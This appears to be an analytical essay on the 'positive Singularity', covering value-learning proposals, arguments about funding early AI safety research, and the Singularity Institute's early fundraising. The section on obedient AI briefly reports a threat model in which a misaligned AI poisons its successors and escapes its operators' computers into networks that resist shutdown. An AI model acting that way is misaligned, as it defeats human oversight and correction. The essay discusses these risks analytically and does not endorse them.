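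The institute therefore suggested that an AI should learn human values by watching people, asking them questions and perhaps scanning their brains. But it might learn the wrong lesson, as in the case of the smiley faces, or learn what people value without caring about it. The difference between knowing human values and caring about them matters more now that language models can describe those values in detail. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing a written constitution that encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical and thoughtful person. In the same article, Sam Altman of OpenAI says he gets nervous when he hears that people think they can carry on training because their model is "a nice guy". Altman has a commercial reason to doubt his competitors, but his worry is sound, because a model that had only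 learned to act like a nice guy would look much the same as one that was.

### What people would want if they knew more

Even a perfect record of today's values would be a poor guide for an AI that might act on it forever. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery. They suggested that the AI should instead do what people would ask of it if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and could reflect on themselves as well as it could.

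Yudkowsky had worked this out more fully in 2004 under the name coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him, so in an important sense he wants box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and claims he would be protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred really wants.

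For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky named three things that should make it more cautious:

- Spread, when it cannot predict what someone would come to want.
- Muddle, when a person's wishes contradict each other, like those of someone who would complain both with a banana and without one.
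- Distance, when the conclusion would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

Under this procedure, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could override a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen, and if human wishes proved too chaotic, it would stop and call a programmer. Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided against building most of them in at the start, because the first version should mainly ask humanity what to replace it with. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

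He raised many of the objections himself. He wrote that a person helping a friend should do only what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering in their lives. He thought a superintelligence needed different precautions, but the danger of overruling people for their own good remains even if the machine predicts better, and it becomes harder for anyone to object.

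The result is also hard to check. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But he was certain that something about even a very good future would horrify us, just as federal civil rights law and interracial marriage would have horrified most Americans in 1800. A horrified judge could not easily tell whether the cause was moral progress or a malfunctioning machine.

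Goertzel and Pitt proposed staying closer to what people want now. Their coherent blended volition would combine the essential parts of different people's values into a compact, harmonious whole, and those people would have to agree that it included enough of their own values. In their example, Bob Jones longs to kill Martians but aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's method would drop the killing because Bob aspires to nonviolence, while a method that looks for humanity's shared values would drop it because hardly anyone else wants it. If nearly everyone wanted to kill Martians, blending might well keep the killing. Blending would be easier to check than extrapolation, but it would protect people less from moral mistakes that most of them share.

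### Control, merger and joyous growth

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously if people could achieve it. "Controlled" and "uncontrolled" are more precise terms than "positive" and "negative" because they specify what research was supposed to provide, which is control. But they can obscure the possibility that people would have complete control of an explosion and use it badly, or that an uncontrolled one would be harmless by luck.

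Kurzweil is more confident, largely because he doesn't expect people and AI to remain separate. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) predicts that nanotechnology will eventually connect our brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving us millions of times the computing power we were born with. He writes that as this happens, we will improve our own thinking quickly enough to adapt. But Bill Hibbard's *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* notes that Kurzweil also wanted faster development of defences against genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and accepted that the defences would be very difficult to build and that failure could be catastrophic.

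His optimism depends on people keeping up with AI. If software alone could speed up AI progress tenfold within a year or two, AI might become superintelligent long before doctors had tested such brain implants, let alone fitted them to billions of people. Everyone would then still depend on alignment. The philosopher Susan Schneider also objects, in the Fortune article, that after enough changes the person who remains may no longer be you. If she is right, people could merge with AI expecting a better life and all die in the process.

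Goertzel proposed that a good outcome would maximize happiness, growth and choice together, a principle he called voluntary joyous growth. Maximizing happiness alone might produce a universe of pleasure with no thought, life or people in it, so he added growth, by which he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. But humans are neither very happy nor very complex compared with what might replace them, and he admitted that a universe maximizing only happiness and growth would probably not include them for long, so he added choice.

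Valuing choice gives people only weak protection, because when two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. In a dispute between people and a superintelligence, that would usually be the superintelligence. He tentatively preferred this future, which he called "AI Buddha", to "AI Big Brother", a machine dictator that keeps the peace, makes people prosperous and stops anyone from inventing dangerous technology. He thought people needed to use early AIs to study both much further before choosing.

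By 2012 he was writing less about the ideal outcome and more about improving the odds of a good one. He and Pitt proposed nine methods, including teaching ethics to AI through rich interaction with people and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They also wanted to develop advanced AI sooner, before the world had so much computing infrastructure that careless groups could build it by brute force. That opportunity has probably passed, since a few companies now own enough hardware to run millions of AI systems as researchers.

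### When obedient AI is not enough

An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and new materials years or decades sooner. Chan and colleagues also see three ways it could do great harm, only one of which requires AI to disobey.

Capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up defence about as much as attack. In biology, it might design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon might also arrive before safeguards against misuse are ready, and this could lead to harm even if the AI followed instructions perfectly.

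Friendly AI was meant to prevent the danger of losing control. As AI takes over the research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could then "poison" its successors by passing on bad goals, or escape its operators' computers and form networks that are hard to shut down. Chan and colleagues say that recent systems have become harder to oversee and that nobody has found a reliable way to use AI to supervise AI. Good's proviso, that the machine must be docile enough to explain how to control it, is no easier to meet if people no longer understand how the machine is built.

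Checks on power can erode even if alignment succeeds completely. Governments, courts, companies and rival states restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. A state might use AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who foresaw this might threaten to attack first. A small group with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. Rulers have also always needed many officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse to help. If AI does their work, fewer people need to agree before somebody seizes power, and the danger is greater if the AI is perfectly obedient, because it will not refuse.

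Keeping powerful AI in a few secure laboratories may make it easier to control and harder for terrorists to obtain, but it also concentrates power. Goertzel and Pitt favoured open development partly because they distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They accepted that malicious groups could copy an open project and said they had no rigorous way to weigh the two risks against each other. Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. It would also make those capabilities available to more people who might misuse them.

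None of this is certain. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give people more time to respond. Physical experiments, supply chains and regulation could also slow its effects, and AI could speed up safety research.

### Is "positive Singularity" a useful idea?

In the Fortune article, Altman asks "aligned to whose values?" and what happens if different parts of humanity disagree. Goertzel answered the first question in an early essay, explaining that by "positive" he meant "in accordance with Ben Goertzel's value system". Two years later he acknowledged that most of the world's value systems would probably call the transition he hoped for wrong, and he limited his discussion to those that allowed for it.

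Yudkowsky tried to avoid deciding the question himself by referring it back to humanity. He thought programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. But someone still has to decide whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky would have started with the people alive at the time and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees. AI systems raise the same problem. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft says flatly that they are not conscious and must remain that way. If AI systems do turn out to be conscious, a future that is excellent for people could contain enormous suffering. Calling that future positive "by human values" would not settle whether it was good unless those values included concern for machines.

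Many futures would be neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. People might be healthy and rich but have no say in how they are governed, or a few countries might flourish while the rest fall behind. Someone who cares mostly about peace and prosperity would consider Goertzel's AI Big Brother a success, while someone who cares mostly about freedom would consider it a permanent disaster. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists many separate challenges, and people could easily handle some well and others badly.

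This is a practical difficulty for donors. Suppose a research programme cuts the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%, but raises the chance of permanent rule by whoever owns the machines by the same ten percentage points. That is an improvement if such a world is better than no world, but it doesn't make a positive Singularity any more likely. Raising the odds of a good outcome can therefore require different work from lowering the odds of the worst one. The word "positive" is a useful reminder that survival is not the whole aim, but it helps little in choosing between projects. Even success would leave open the question of what counts as positive. In Calum Chace's *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Goertzel remarks that with a benign superintelligence we could have almost any outcome we liked, and the challenge would be deciding which ones were positive.

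Finally, most people have never agreed to a Singularity, and one could turn out well for nearly everybody and still have been wrong to impose on them. One reply is that nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution either, and that refusing AI would also impose a choice on people who might die of diseases it could have cured. But the Industrial Revolution did not carry an acknowledged risk of killing everyone, and the people who might benefit from a cure have not agreed to that risk on behalf of the rest. Extrapolated volition deals with consent better than most proposals, since the AI would replace itself or shut down if it found that humanity did not want it, but somebody would already have built it by then.

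## Why pay for safety research decades before it is needed?

In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, and that they couldn't be confident of seeing one in the next few decades. They asked for money to make it safe anyway. Charities usually raise money for problems that already exist, so the request needed an unusual argument. It rests on five premises:

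1. The stakes are very large, because the transition to superhuman intelligence could kill everyone or make life far better.
2. People can influence the outcome beforehand.
3. A fast takeoff would leave no time to start the research once it began.
4. Few people work on the problem, so each extra person or dollar matters more than it would in a crowded field.
5. Early work compounds, because it attracts people and produces knowledge that later work can use.

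If all five are true, a dollar spent early could do an unusual amount of good. Salamon concentrated on the first three in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, the talk that opened the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit. She compared steering an intelligence explosion that had already started to controlling an atomic bomb while it goes off. In her view, people could only choose what kind of explosion it would be before it began.

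Only the premise about a fast takeoff requires an intelligence explosion. A slow transition could still end in disaster, for instance if a small group used obedient AI to seize power. It would also give people more chances to influence the result. The stakes don't have to include extinction either. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he saw little need to distinguish sharply between extinction and other global catastrophes. The premise that the work was neglected was true at the time. In 2011, Yudkowsky's team for designing Friendly AI had two members, including him.

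An early intelligence explosion would weaken the premise about compounding, because a field that grows by 10% a year is 17 times as large after thirty years but only 1.6 times as large after five.

The case for starting safety research decades early depends mostly on the assumption of a fast takeoff. A donor who didn't share that assumption could accept the rest of the argument and still wait until the danger was easier to see.

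### Is a sudden explosion the only reason to start early?

Hanson came close to saying so in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). "Foom" is a nickname for the local intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky expected, in which one AI pulls ahead of all others and becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months.

Hanson argues that if no system gets far ahead, whoever builds an AI has good reasons to keep control of it, because otherwise they would lose their investment and could be sued. Everyone else can rely on law, competition, social norms and politics. These already restrain companies and nations, none of which has destroyed the world so far, though they are more powerful than most individuals and, in his view, smarter.

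In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson explained why the timing of safety research depends on how suddenly AI could arrive. Suppose human-level AI is, on average, 200 years away. If it could arrive in a single jump at any time, there is about a 0.5% chance of it each year, or almost 10% over the next twenty years, so someone should prepare now. If it will come from many small advances, it might arrive 10% early or late, but it is very unlikely to arrive next year. Hanson expected small advances and thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He compared building an AI safety field in 2019 to asking people in the year 1000 to build a field for preventing nuclear war.

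The reasoning is sound, but the century now looks far too long, since AI already does much of the coding and some of the research at the companies that build it. The comparison with the year 1000 fails for the same reason. Hanson accepted that a field is worth building once people will need it in about the time it takes to build.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied to Hanson in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which gives reasons to hurry even if no single AI takes over:

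- Property rights may not protect people from AIs that are far more capable than they are.
- Aligned AI will probably cost more to design and run, so if the first human-level AIs are not aligned, aligned ones may never catch up.
- AIs could take over most of the economy in a time that seems long to them but short to us.
- A superintelligence could change what people believe and value, and nobody would know how to defend their own mind without an equally capable, aligned AI.

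These are reasons to have a solution ready in time, but they don't show how long it takes to find one. Hanson answered that solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources, so people could save their resources and spend them all at once when the danger was clearer. Others in the discussion replied that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast.

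The advantage of starting early depends on λ, the exponent in the growth equation. If λ is 1, a hundred researchers achieve as much in one year as ten do in ten years. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. The ten then achieve about 1.6 times as much as the hundred if λ is 0.8, and about 3.2 times as much if it is 0.5. Starting early therefore helps, but the advantage is not overwhelming unless the work is very hard to divide. Dai thinks some of the work is that hard to divide, because the safest approaches to alignment seem to require solving philosophical problems that could take a century.

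For many people, the disagreement still depends on how quickly AI could improve itself. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to another of Hanson's posts, calls the possibility of very rapid self-improvement "a huge crux". But even a donor who puts the chance of a local explosion at only 10% has some reason to fund research early, because such an explosion would leave no time to start later.

### What to do early and what to leave for later

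The institute did not propose to solve the whole problem in advance. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected it to become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer. They therefore wanted to spend money first on work whose benefits would grow over time, and since they were too small to do all the research themselves, they planned to "seed" four research programmes that others could take over:

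- **Friendly AI.** Computer scientists would study programs that rewrite themselves while keeping the same goals. They could start from Gödel machines, theoretical programs that change their own code only after proving that the change is an improvement.
- **Brain emulation.** Neuroscientists would investigate whether computers could run copies of the brains of particular people whose motives were known, while social scientists worked out laws for a world with such copies.
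- **Models of AI risk.** Researchers would use economics, game theory and computer security to estimate how AI might develop and where further work would help most.
- **Better institutions.** Society would learn to forecast better, combine expert opinions, allow for its biases about catastrophes, and avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

The institute's Singularity Summits and its Visiting Fellows programme were meant to find people for this work.

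Ord gives a more general account of which work should come first in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. The main reason to delay work on such a risk is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Ord calls this nearsightedness. Somebody might spend ten years working to make self-improving AI safe and then discover that another risk was worse, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

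Ord gives four reasons to work early. If everyone is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more wasted effort than a late one. Skills and good organisation are worth more to people who have longer to use them. Effort can also produce more effort, and he thinks an hour spent recruiting people to a young movement could well bring in a hundred hours of later work. Finally, some research has to be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. He is least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knows of involve delays of only a couple of years.

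Ord concluded in 2014 that people should spend the next decade mostly on growth, training and choosing a direction, and leave most of the detailed research for later. He guessed that an hour of detailed research done then might be worth less than a tenth as much as an hour done later, while an hour spent on growth or changing course might be worth ten times as much as a later hour. If both guesses are right, the second use of an hour is at least a hundred times as valuable as the first, so the choice of work could matter more than the choice of cause. He still supported some early research, because it is hard to attract academics and donors to a field with no results, or to learn whether the risk is real.

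By this standard, some of the institute's four programmes were more promising than others. Better forecasting and international cooperation would be useful whatever AI turned out to be like, and models of risk could help people decide what to work on next. The work on self-rewriting programs depended much more on a guess about how engineers would build AI. Companies now train AI instead of programming it by hand, so this work was very vulnerable to nearsightedness.

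Ord's schedule also assumed that roughly human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on surveys in which the median expert gave even odds of it by 2040 or 2050. If AI automates AI research by 2030, the decade of growth would have used up most of the available time. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that the people preparing for it should plan a portfolio of work that allows for this uncertainty. Nobody can do all of this work alone, but some people can prepare for an early date while others invest in the long run.

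### Eight lives per dollar

Salamon also gave the last talk of the 2009 Summit, a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" of how much good it does to work on AI risk. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a forum post inspired by the talk, lists her inputs:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People eventually build AI, if nothing else destroys humanity first | 80% |
| Without safeguards, the AI kills us | 80% |
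| We manage to build safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is what saves us | 30% |

The four numbers multiply to about 7.7%, which appears as 7% in the post. Seven percent of the 7 billion people then alive is about 490 million expected lives. Salamon told the audience that this came to something like 800 lives for every $100 of funding or half a day of someone's time. If she got the funding figure by dividing the lives by a total cost, that cost must have been about $60 million.

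The 7% is the chance that AI would otherwise kill everyone and that the work then under way prevents it. The New Atlantis (2009), in a sceptical report from the conference, mistook this for the chance of the world ending. On her inputs, that chance is much higher, at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38%.

Salamon warned her listeners not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and estimated figures, and advised them to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she said the bargain seemed robust, and that a slow takeoff might make it only about ten times worse. Some years later she thought the question was more complicated. She had lowered her estimate of what a donation achieves, though it was still high, and she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

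The warning was right, but the claim of robustness was wrong. The 30% in the last row is an enormous amount of credit to give a few people working on a technology that did not exist, and nothing in the calculation supports it. Dividing the total benefit by the total cost also gives an average, but a donor needs to know what one *more* dollar would do. If the first $50 million did nearly all the good, the rest would save far fewer than eight lives per dollar.

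Jim Babcock tried to estimate the effect of an extra dollar directly in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011). His model assumes that one researcher, drawn at random from everyone in the field, has the key insight that makes AI possible, and that humanity survives only if this person takes safety seriously. Let A be the probability of a dangerous AI, R the share of researchers whom 100 good papers on safety would persuade, and C the cost of a paper. Then:

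reduction in risk per dollar = (A × R) / (100 × C) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10^−9

Babcock wrote that this would save a little over two lives per dollar. With 7 billion people, the correct figure is 21. His result was so large that it made him suspicious of the model, but he couldn't find a reason to reduce it by another factor of a thousand, which he thought it would take to make the work an ordinary bargain.

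Babcock's readers gave several reasons to lower his estimate. Yudkowsky objected that a researcher who worries about safety still doesn't know how to build a safe AI. If that person gives up, the next researcher to have the same idea poses the same danger, so persuasion only buys a little time. Another reader pointed out that careless projects move faster and so are more likely to win. A third suggested reducing the estimate tenfold for one problem and thirtyfold for another, which raises the cost from about five cents per life to about $14. A fourth replaced the 10% risk with 0.000001%, which raises the cost to about $480,000 per life, and asked why anyone should prefer Babcock's number. The model can't be used to settle that question, because its result is only as good as the probabilities people put into it.

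### The number that decides the answer

A simpler example shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose $1 million of research lowers the chance that all 8 billion people die by one in a million. It saves 8,000 lives in expectation:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives

$1,000,000 ÷ 8,000 = $125 per life

If the effect is a thousand times smaller, at one in a billion, the same money saves eight lives in expectation, or $125,000 per life saved.

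Charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for about $5,000. At $125 per life, the research is 40 times better than malaria nets, and at $125,000 it is 25 times worse. The two are equal if $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by one in 40 million. Nobody can measure a change that small in the risk of an event that has never happened, or rerun the century without the grant to see what difference it made. A donor can judge whether a research group is competent or whether other researchers use its work, but cannot use those judgements to estimate the probability of extinction accurately enough for this comparison.

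Governments accept a much higher cost per life saved than the best charities do. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. By that standard, even $125,000 is a bargain, and avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average income. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concludes that in most of his scenarios it is worth spending at least 1% of national income every year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing.

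This conclusion also depends on how well the spending works, which Jones has to assume. In his central case, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and a whole year's national income would remove half of that. This would cost about $85,000 per person, and the benefit would be a quarter of one percent of $10 million, or $25,000. Even the first dollars, which the model treats as the most effective, would return only about 40 cents each. Yet Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of income a year, apparently because his model counts ten years of spending as one. His percentages therefore look too high on his own assumptions. People should still be willing to pay a lot to avoid even a 1% risk of extinction, if there is an effective way to spend the money.

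Jones also writes about a risk that might arrive in 10 to 20 years, so his argument supports a large programme shortly before the danger better than it supports a small grant decades earlier.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

Counting people who have not been born is one way to make the unmeasured number matter less. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that every delay in settling other galaxies prevents an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so for a utilitarian, whether people settle them matters far more than how soon. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

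Bostrom later estimated that the future could hold 10^52 lives of a hundred years each, if people spread through space and learned to run minds on computers. With that many lives at stake, almost any reduction in risk seems to beat every other use of money. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that nobody can tell whether giving $1,000 to the institute lowers the risk by 10^−17 or by about 10^−66. The first reduction would save 10^35 lives in expectation, while the second would save practically none.

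Philosophers call the underlying problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to bring you an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe it, but if you decide by multiplying probabilities by values, you will hand over the wallet, because the stranger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt. Reasoning that anyone can exploit this way must be flawed, even if it is hard to say where.

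In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Matthews. He argued that nobody should use a probability like 10^−66, because it is far smaller than people realise. He imagined a tornado sucking up a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. A meteorite then hits the researcher, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, the presidential election ends in a tie, and the ticket in his pocket wins the lottery for the second week running. Alexander estimated the probability of all this at about ten times 10^−66. A donation to safety research is surely more likely than that to help prevent a disaster.

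Alexander is right about 10^−66, but his reply doesn't make the argument work. If 10^52 lives are at stake, any project with even a remote connection to human survival has an enormous expected value at any believable probability. A calculation that gives two research groups astronomical scores doesn't help a donor choose between them. The same arithmetic also turns a tiny chance of doing harm into an enormous expected loss.

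The better reply is that the case for funding doesn't depend on 10^52 lives. Alexander himself says that people worried about AI rarely use this argument. Salamon's 7% and Jones's 1% are far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and both calculations count only people who are alive. One donor's share of the effect is tiny, but so is the effect of one vote in a national election, and few people think voting is a case of Pascal's mugging. The comparison with voting fails only if the whole research effort has a negligible chance of working.

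### Work that misses, or makes things worse

Early research may turn out to be irrelevant, which a donor can account for by lowering the estimated effect. Harmful research is a more serious problem because it can make the expected effect negative. Suppose the $1 million grant has a 60% chance of lowering extinction risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The cost per expected life saved then rises from $125 to $625. At even odds, the grant has no effect on the risk on average, and at worse odds it increases the risk.

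Safety work could do harm in several ways. Careful teams might slow down and let reckless ones win. Public warnings that AI could become a weapon might attract military interest. In the discussion of Babcock's model, Carl Shulman of the institute credited Hanson with the point that bad, well-publicized work can damage a young field's reputation and drive good researchers away. Hanson told AI Impacts that if many people warn about AI too early, the public may learn to dismiss such warnings as fearmongering before the danger arrives. Ord worried that a movement that grew too quickly might lose its values or collapse.

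A more technical version appears in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, which gave a 20% chance to a world where intelligence follows clean mathematical principles and a 60% chance to one where it is messy and can only be developed by experiment. The institute was preparing for clean AI. If it also discouraged people from working on messy AI, it could make the more likely world less safe, because hardly anyone there would know how to make messy systems friendly. A commenter replied that ideas from one kind of research often help the other, so there was no need to suppress either.

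None of these harms is certain, and doing nothing also has risks. But the possibility of harm gives donors a reason to prefer work that is useful under many assumptions and easy to stop. It is also a reason not to choose projects only by the size of their estimated effect, since a project that can greatly change the outcome can usually make it better or worse.

### How much is the future worth?

Economists usually give less weight to benefits that arrive later. According to *The AI Dilemma*, a forum summary of Jones's earlier work on growth and existential risk, American and British practice is to discount the future by roughly 2% to 4% a year, while longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future, often use a rate below 1%.

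Discounting makes little difference to the argument based on people already alive. At 3% a year, a life saved in thirty years counts for about 41% of a life saved today, so the $125 becomes about $300. But at the same rate, a benefit 10,000 years away is divided by about 10^128, which reduces the value of the 10^52 lives in Bostrom's future to practically nothing.

Many philosophers reply that a life does not matter less because it comes later. A person born in 2300 will feel pain just as we do. It makes sense to discount money if future people are richer, because an extra dollar will help them less, and to discount any benefit for the chance that it never arrives, but neither is a reason to discount the life itself. This reply seems right, but the chance that the benefit never arrives is a separate and serious problem.

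Thorstad develops it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). He extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. The simplest version assumes that each century is equally valuable and carries the same risk, r. The expected number of future centuries is then:

(1 − r) / r

If r is 20%, humanity can expect four more centuries, and removing this century's risk completely raises that to five. If r is 1%, removing this century's risk raises the expected number of centuries from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one. Surviving this century's danger therefore adds little to the distant future if every later century is just as dangerous. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains a whole century when r is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century when r is 20%, so a more pessimistic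 estimate of r makes each point of reduction worth less.

The result changes if the present is unusually dangerous, an idea known as the time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but only 0.1% in every century after it. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about a thousand centuries, counting this one, so removing the 20% risk adds about 200 centuries to its expected future. Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect such a large and lasting fall in risk. Believers in a positive Singularity can offer a reason, since a friendly superintelligence might protect people from all other dangers. But it would have to keep doing so for a very long time, and people would first have to build it safely, which is the most dangerous step.

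Thorstad's argument is strong against claims about 10^52 lives but much weaker against the case for protecting the 8 billion people alive now, whose lives are worth saving even if their descendants face other dangers.

### Investing the money instead

A donor who accepts all of this could still invest the money and donate it later. At a real return of 3% a year, $1 million becomes about $2.4 million in thirty years, when people should know much more about what kind of AI they face.

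Ord's guesses allow a rough comparison. If a dollar spent on specific research at the later date is worth 1, a dollar spent on the same research now is worth less than 0.1, a dollar invested for thirty years is worth 2.4, and a dollar spent now on growing the field or changing course is worth perhaps 10. On these figures, saving is much better than funding technical research early, but worse than building the field. The 10 is only a guess, though, and recruitment slows once the people most likely to join have joined.

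Dai raised another difficulty with saving. If the danger becomes obvious, there will be plenty of money for safety research, but it will be hard to turn that money into qualified researchers quickly. Researchers also can't save their working time and let it grow, as donors can with money. Saved money would be worth more if AI systems could do the research themselves, but nobody could have counted on that in 2009.

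Funders who wait also risk missing the period in which money can still make a difference. If that period has a 5% chance of ending each year, a fund growing at 3% loses about 2% of its expected value every year it is not spent, because 1.03 × 0.95 ≈ 0.98. Saving is better only if the fund's growth and what people learn in the meantime together outweigh the risk of being too late.

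## How were donors asked to fund a positive Singularity, and how did they answer?

The Singularity Institute first asked donors for money to build superhuman AI soon. In an email of 1 January 2000, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky announced a plan to reach the Singularity through open-source AI software, which he hoped would start an industry. He set a target date of 2010.

That July he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001 and began taking donations. In the announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute meant to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve itself. Until 2006, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute told the American tax authorities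 that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and now describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

### From building AI to making it safe

The word "Friendly" was there from the start, but Yudkowsky did not yet believe that much could go wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls thinking that if humanity survived long enough, the Singularity would happen and would be too smart to be corrupted. In late 2002 he realized that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, to the extent they made sense at all, would have killed everyone, including him. He decided to stop until he knew it was safe to continue.

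This made it harder to win support for the institute. Yudkowsky writes that AI researchers and the public gave some credit to anyone who could say "I'm ready to write code, just give me the funding," but that anyone who said he wanted to build AI and didn't yet know how to do it lost status at once. The institute now had to ask donors to pay people to think about a machine that they had decided not to build yet.

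The institute took years to shift its focus from building a superhuman AI to reducing the danger of one. In 2001 it started work on Flare, a programming language for writing such an AI, and it cancelled the project in 2003. Around 2005 the danger became a larger part of its public work. It moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area and gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for an academic book on global catastrophes. But in 2008 the institute also helped found OpenCog, a project to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. OpenCog was the project of Goertzel, who was then the institute's director of research. Someone who donated to the institute that year could have been funding research on the danger or an attempt to build AGI. The institute did not add improving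 humanity's chance of surviving future technology to its official purpose until 2010.

The institute's move to California gained it its most important early donor, Peter Thiel, an investor who had co-founded PayPal. Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations between December 2005 and February 2006, and other donors gave enough to receive the full match. In May 2006 the institute held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford, and it held another every year until 2012. The Summits made a small profit and introduced people with money and influence to the institute's ideas. They also attracted many people who were excited about technology in general but not especially worried about AI.

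### The appeal of December 2009

In October 2009 Salamon told the Summit that work on AI risk could save about eight lives per dollar. Two months later the institute began a new campaign. In its appeal, still on MIRI's website, it offered donors "unusually good philanthropic returns", by which it meant "greater odds of a positive Singularity and lesser odds of human extinction". Five sponsors had put up $100,000 to match donations made until the end of February. If other donors gave as much, the institute would have $200,000 for its work in 2010.

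The institute did not estimate how much the odds would improve. It told donors that it had raised the profile of AI risk in academia, formed communities around human rationality and studied other ways to reduce the worst risks, and that creating Friendly AI would take as long as it took. The matching money doubled what a donor achieved only if the sponsors would otherwise have kept the $100,000 or spent it on something less useful. If they would have given it to the institute anyway, each dollar a donor gave added only one dollar to the institute's funds.

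Unusually, each donor to the appeal could choose a grant proposal to fund from the institute's list. Once a proposal was fully funded, the institute would move it to a list of active projects and publicly commit to carrying it out. The institute admitted that it would pay for some projects from its general fund anyway. Donors would decide whether the other projects happened, but choosing one that was already going ahead made little difference, because the institute could then spend its own money on something else.

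Most donors did not want to choose which papers to fund. Carl Shulman, who worked at the institute, later said that the campaign's money had gone mainly to general funds and that donors had fully funded only two specific papers. Many of the planned papers came out late, and the system for reporting progress to donors largely failed.

The donors' choice to give to the general fund is understandable, because trusting the staff was easier than comparing proposals. They would have had to judge whether a paper on collective action, for example, would do more for the Singularity than one on containing a superintelligence, and even the institute could not measure that. But the public commitments depended on people funding particular projects, so donors who gave to the general fund gave up most of their means of checking what the institute did.

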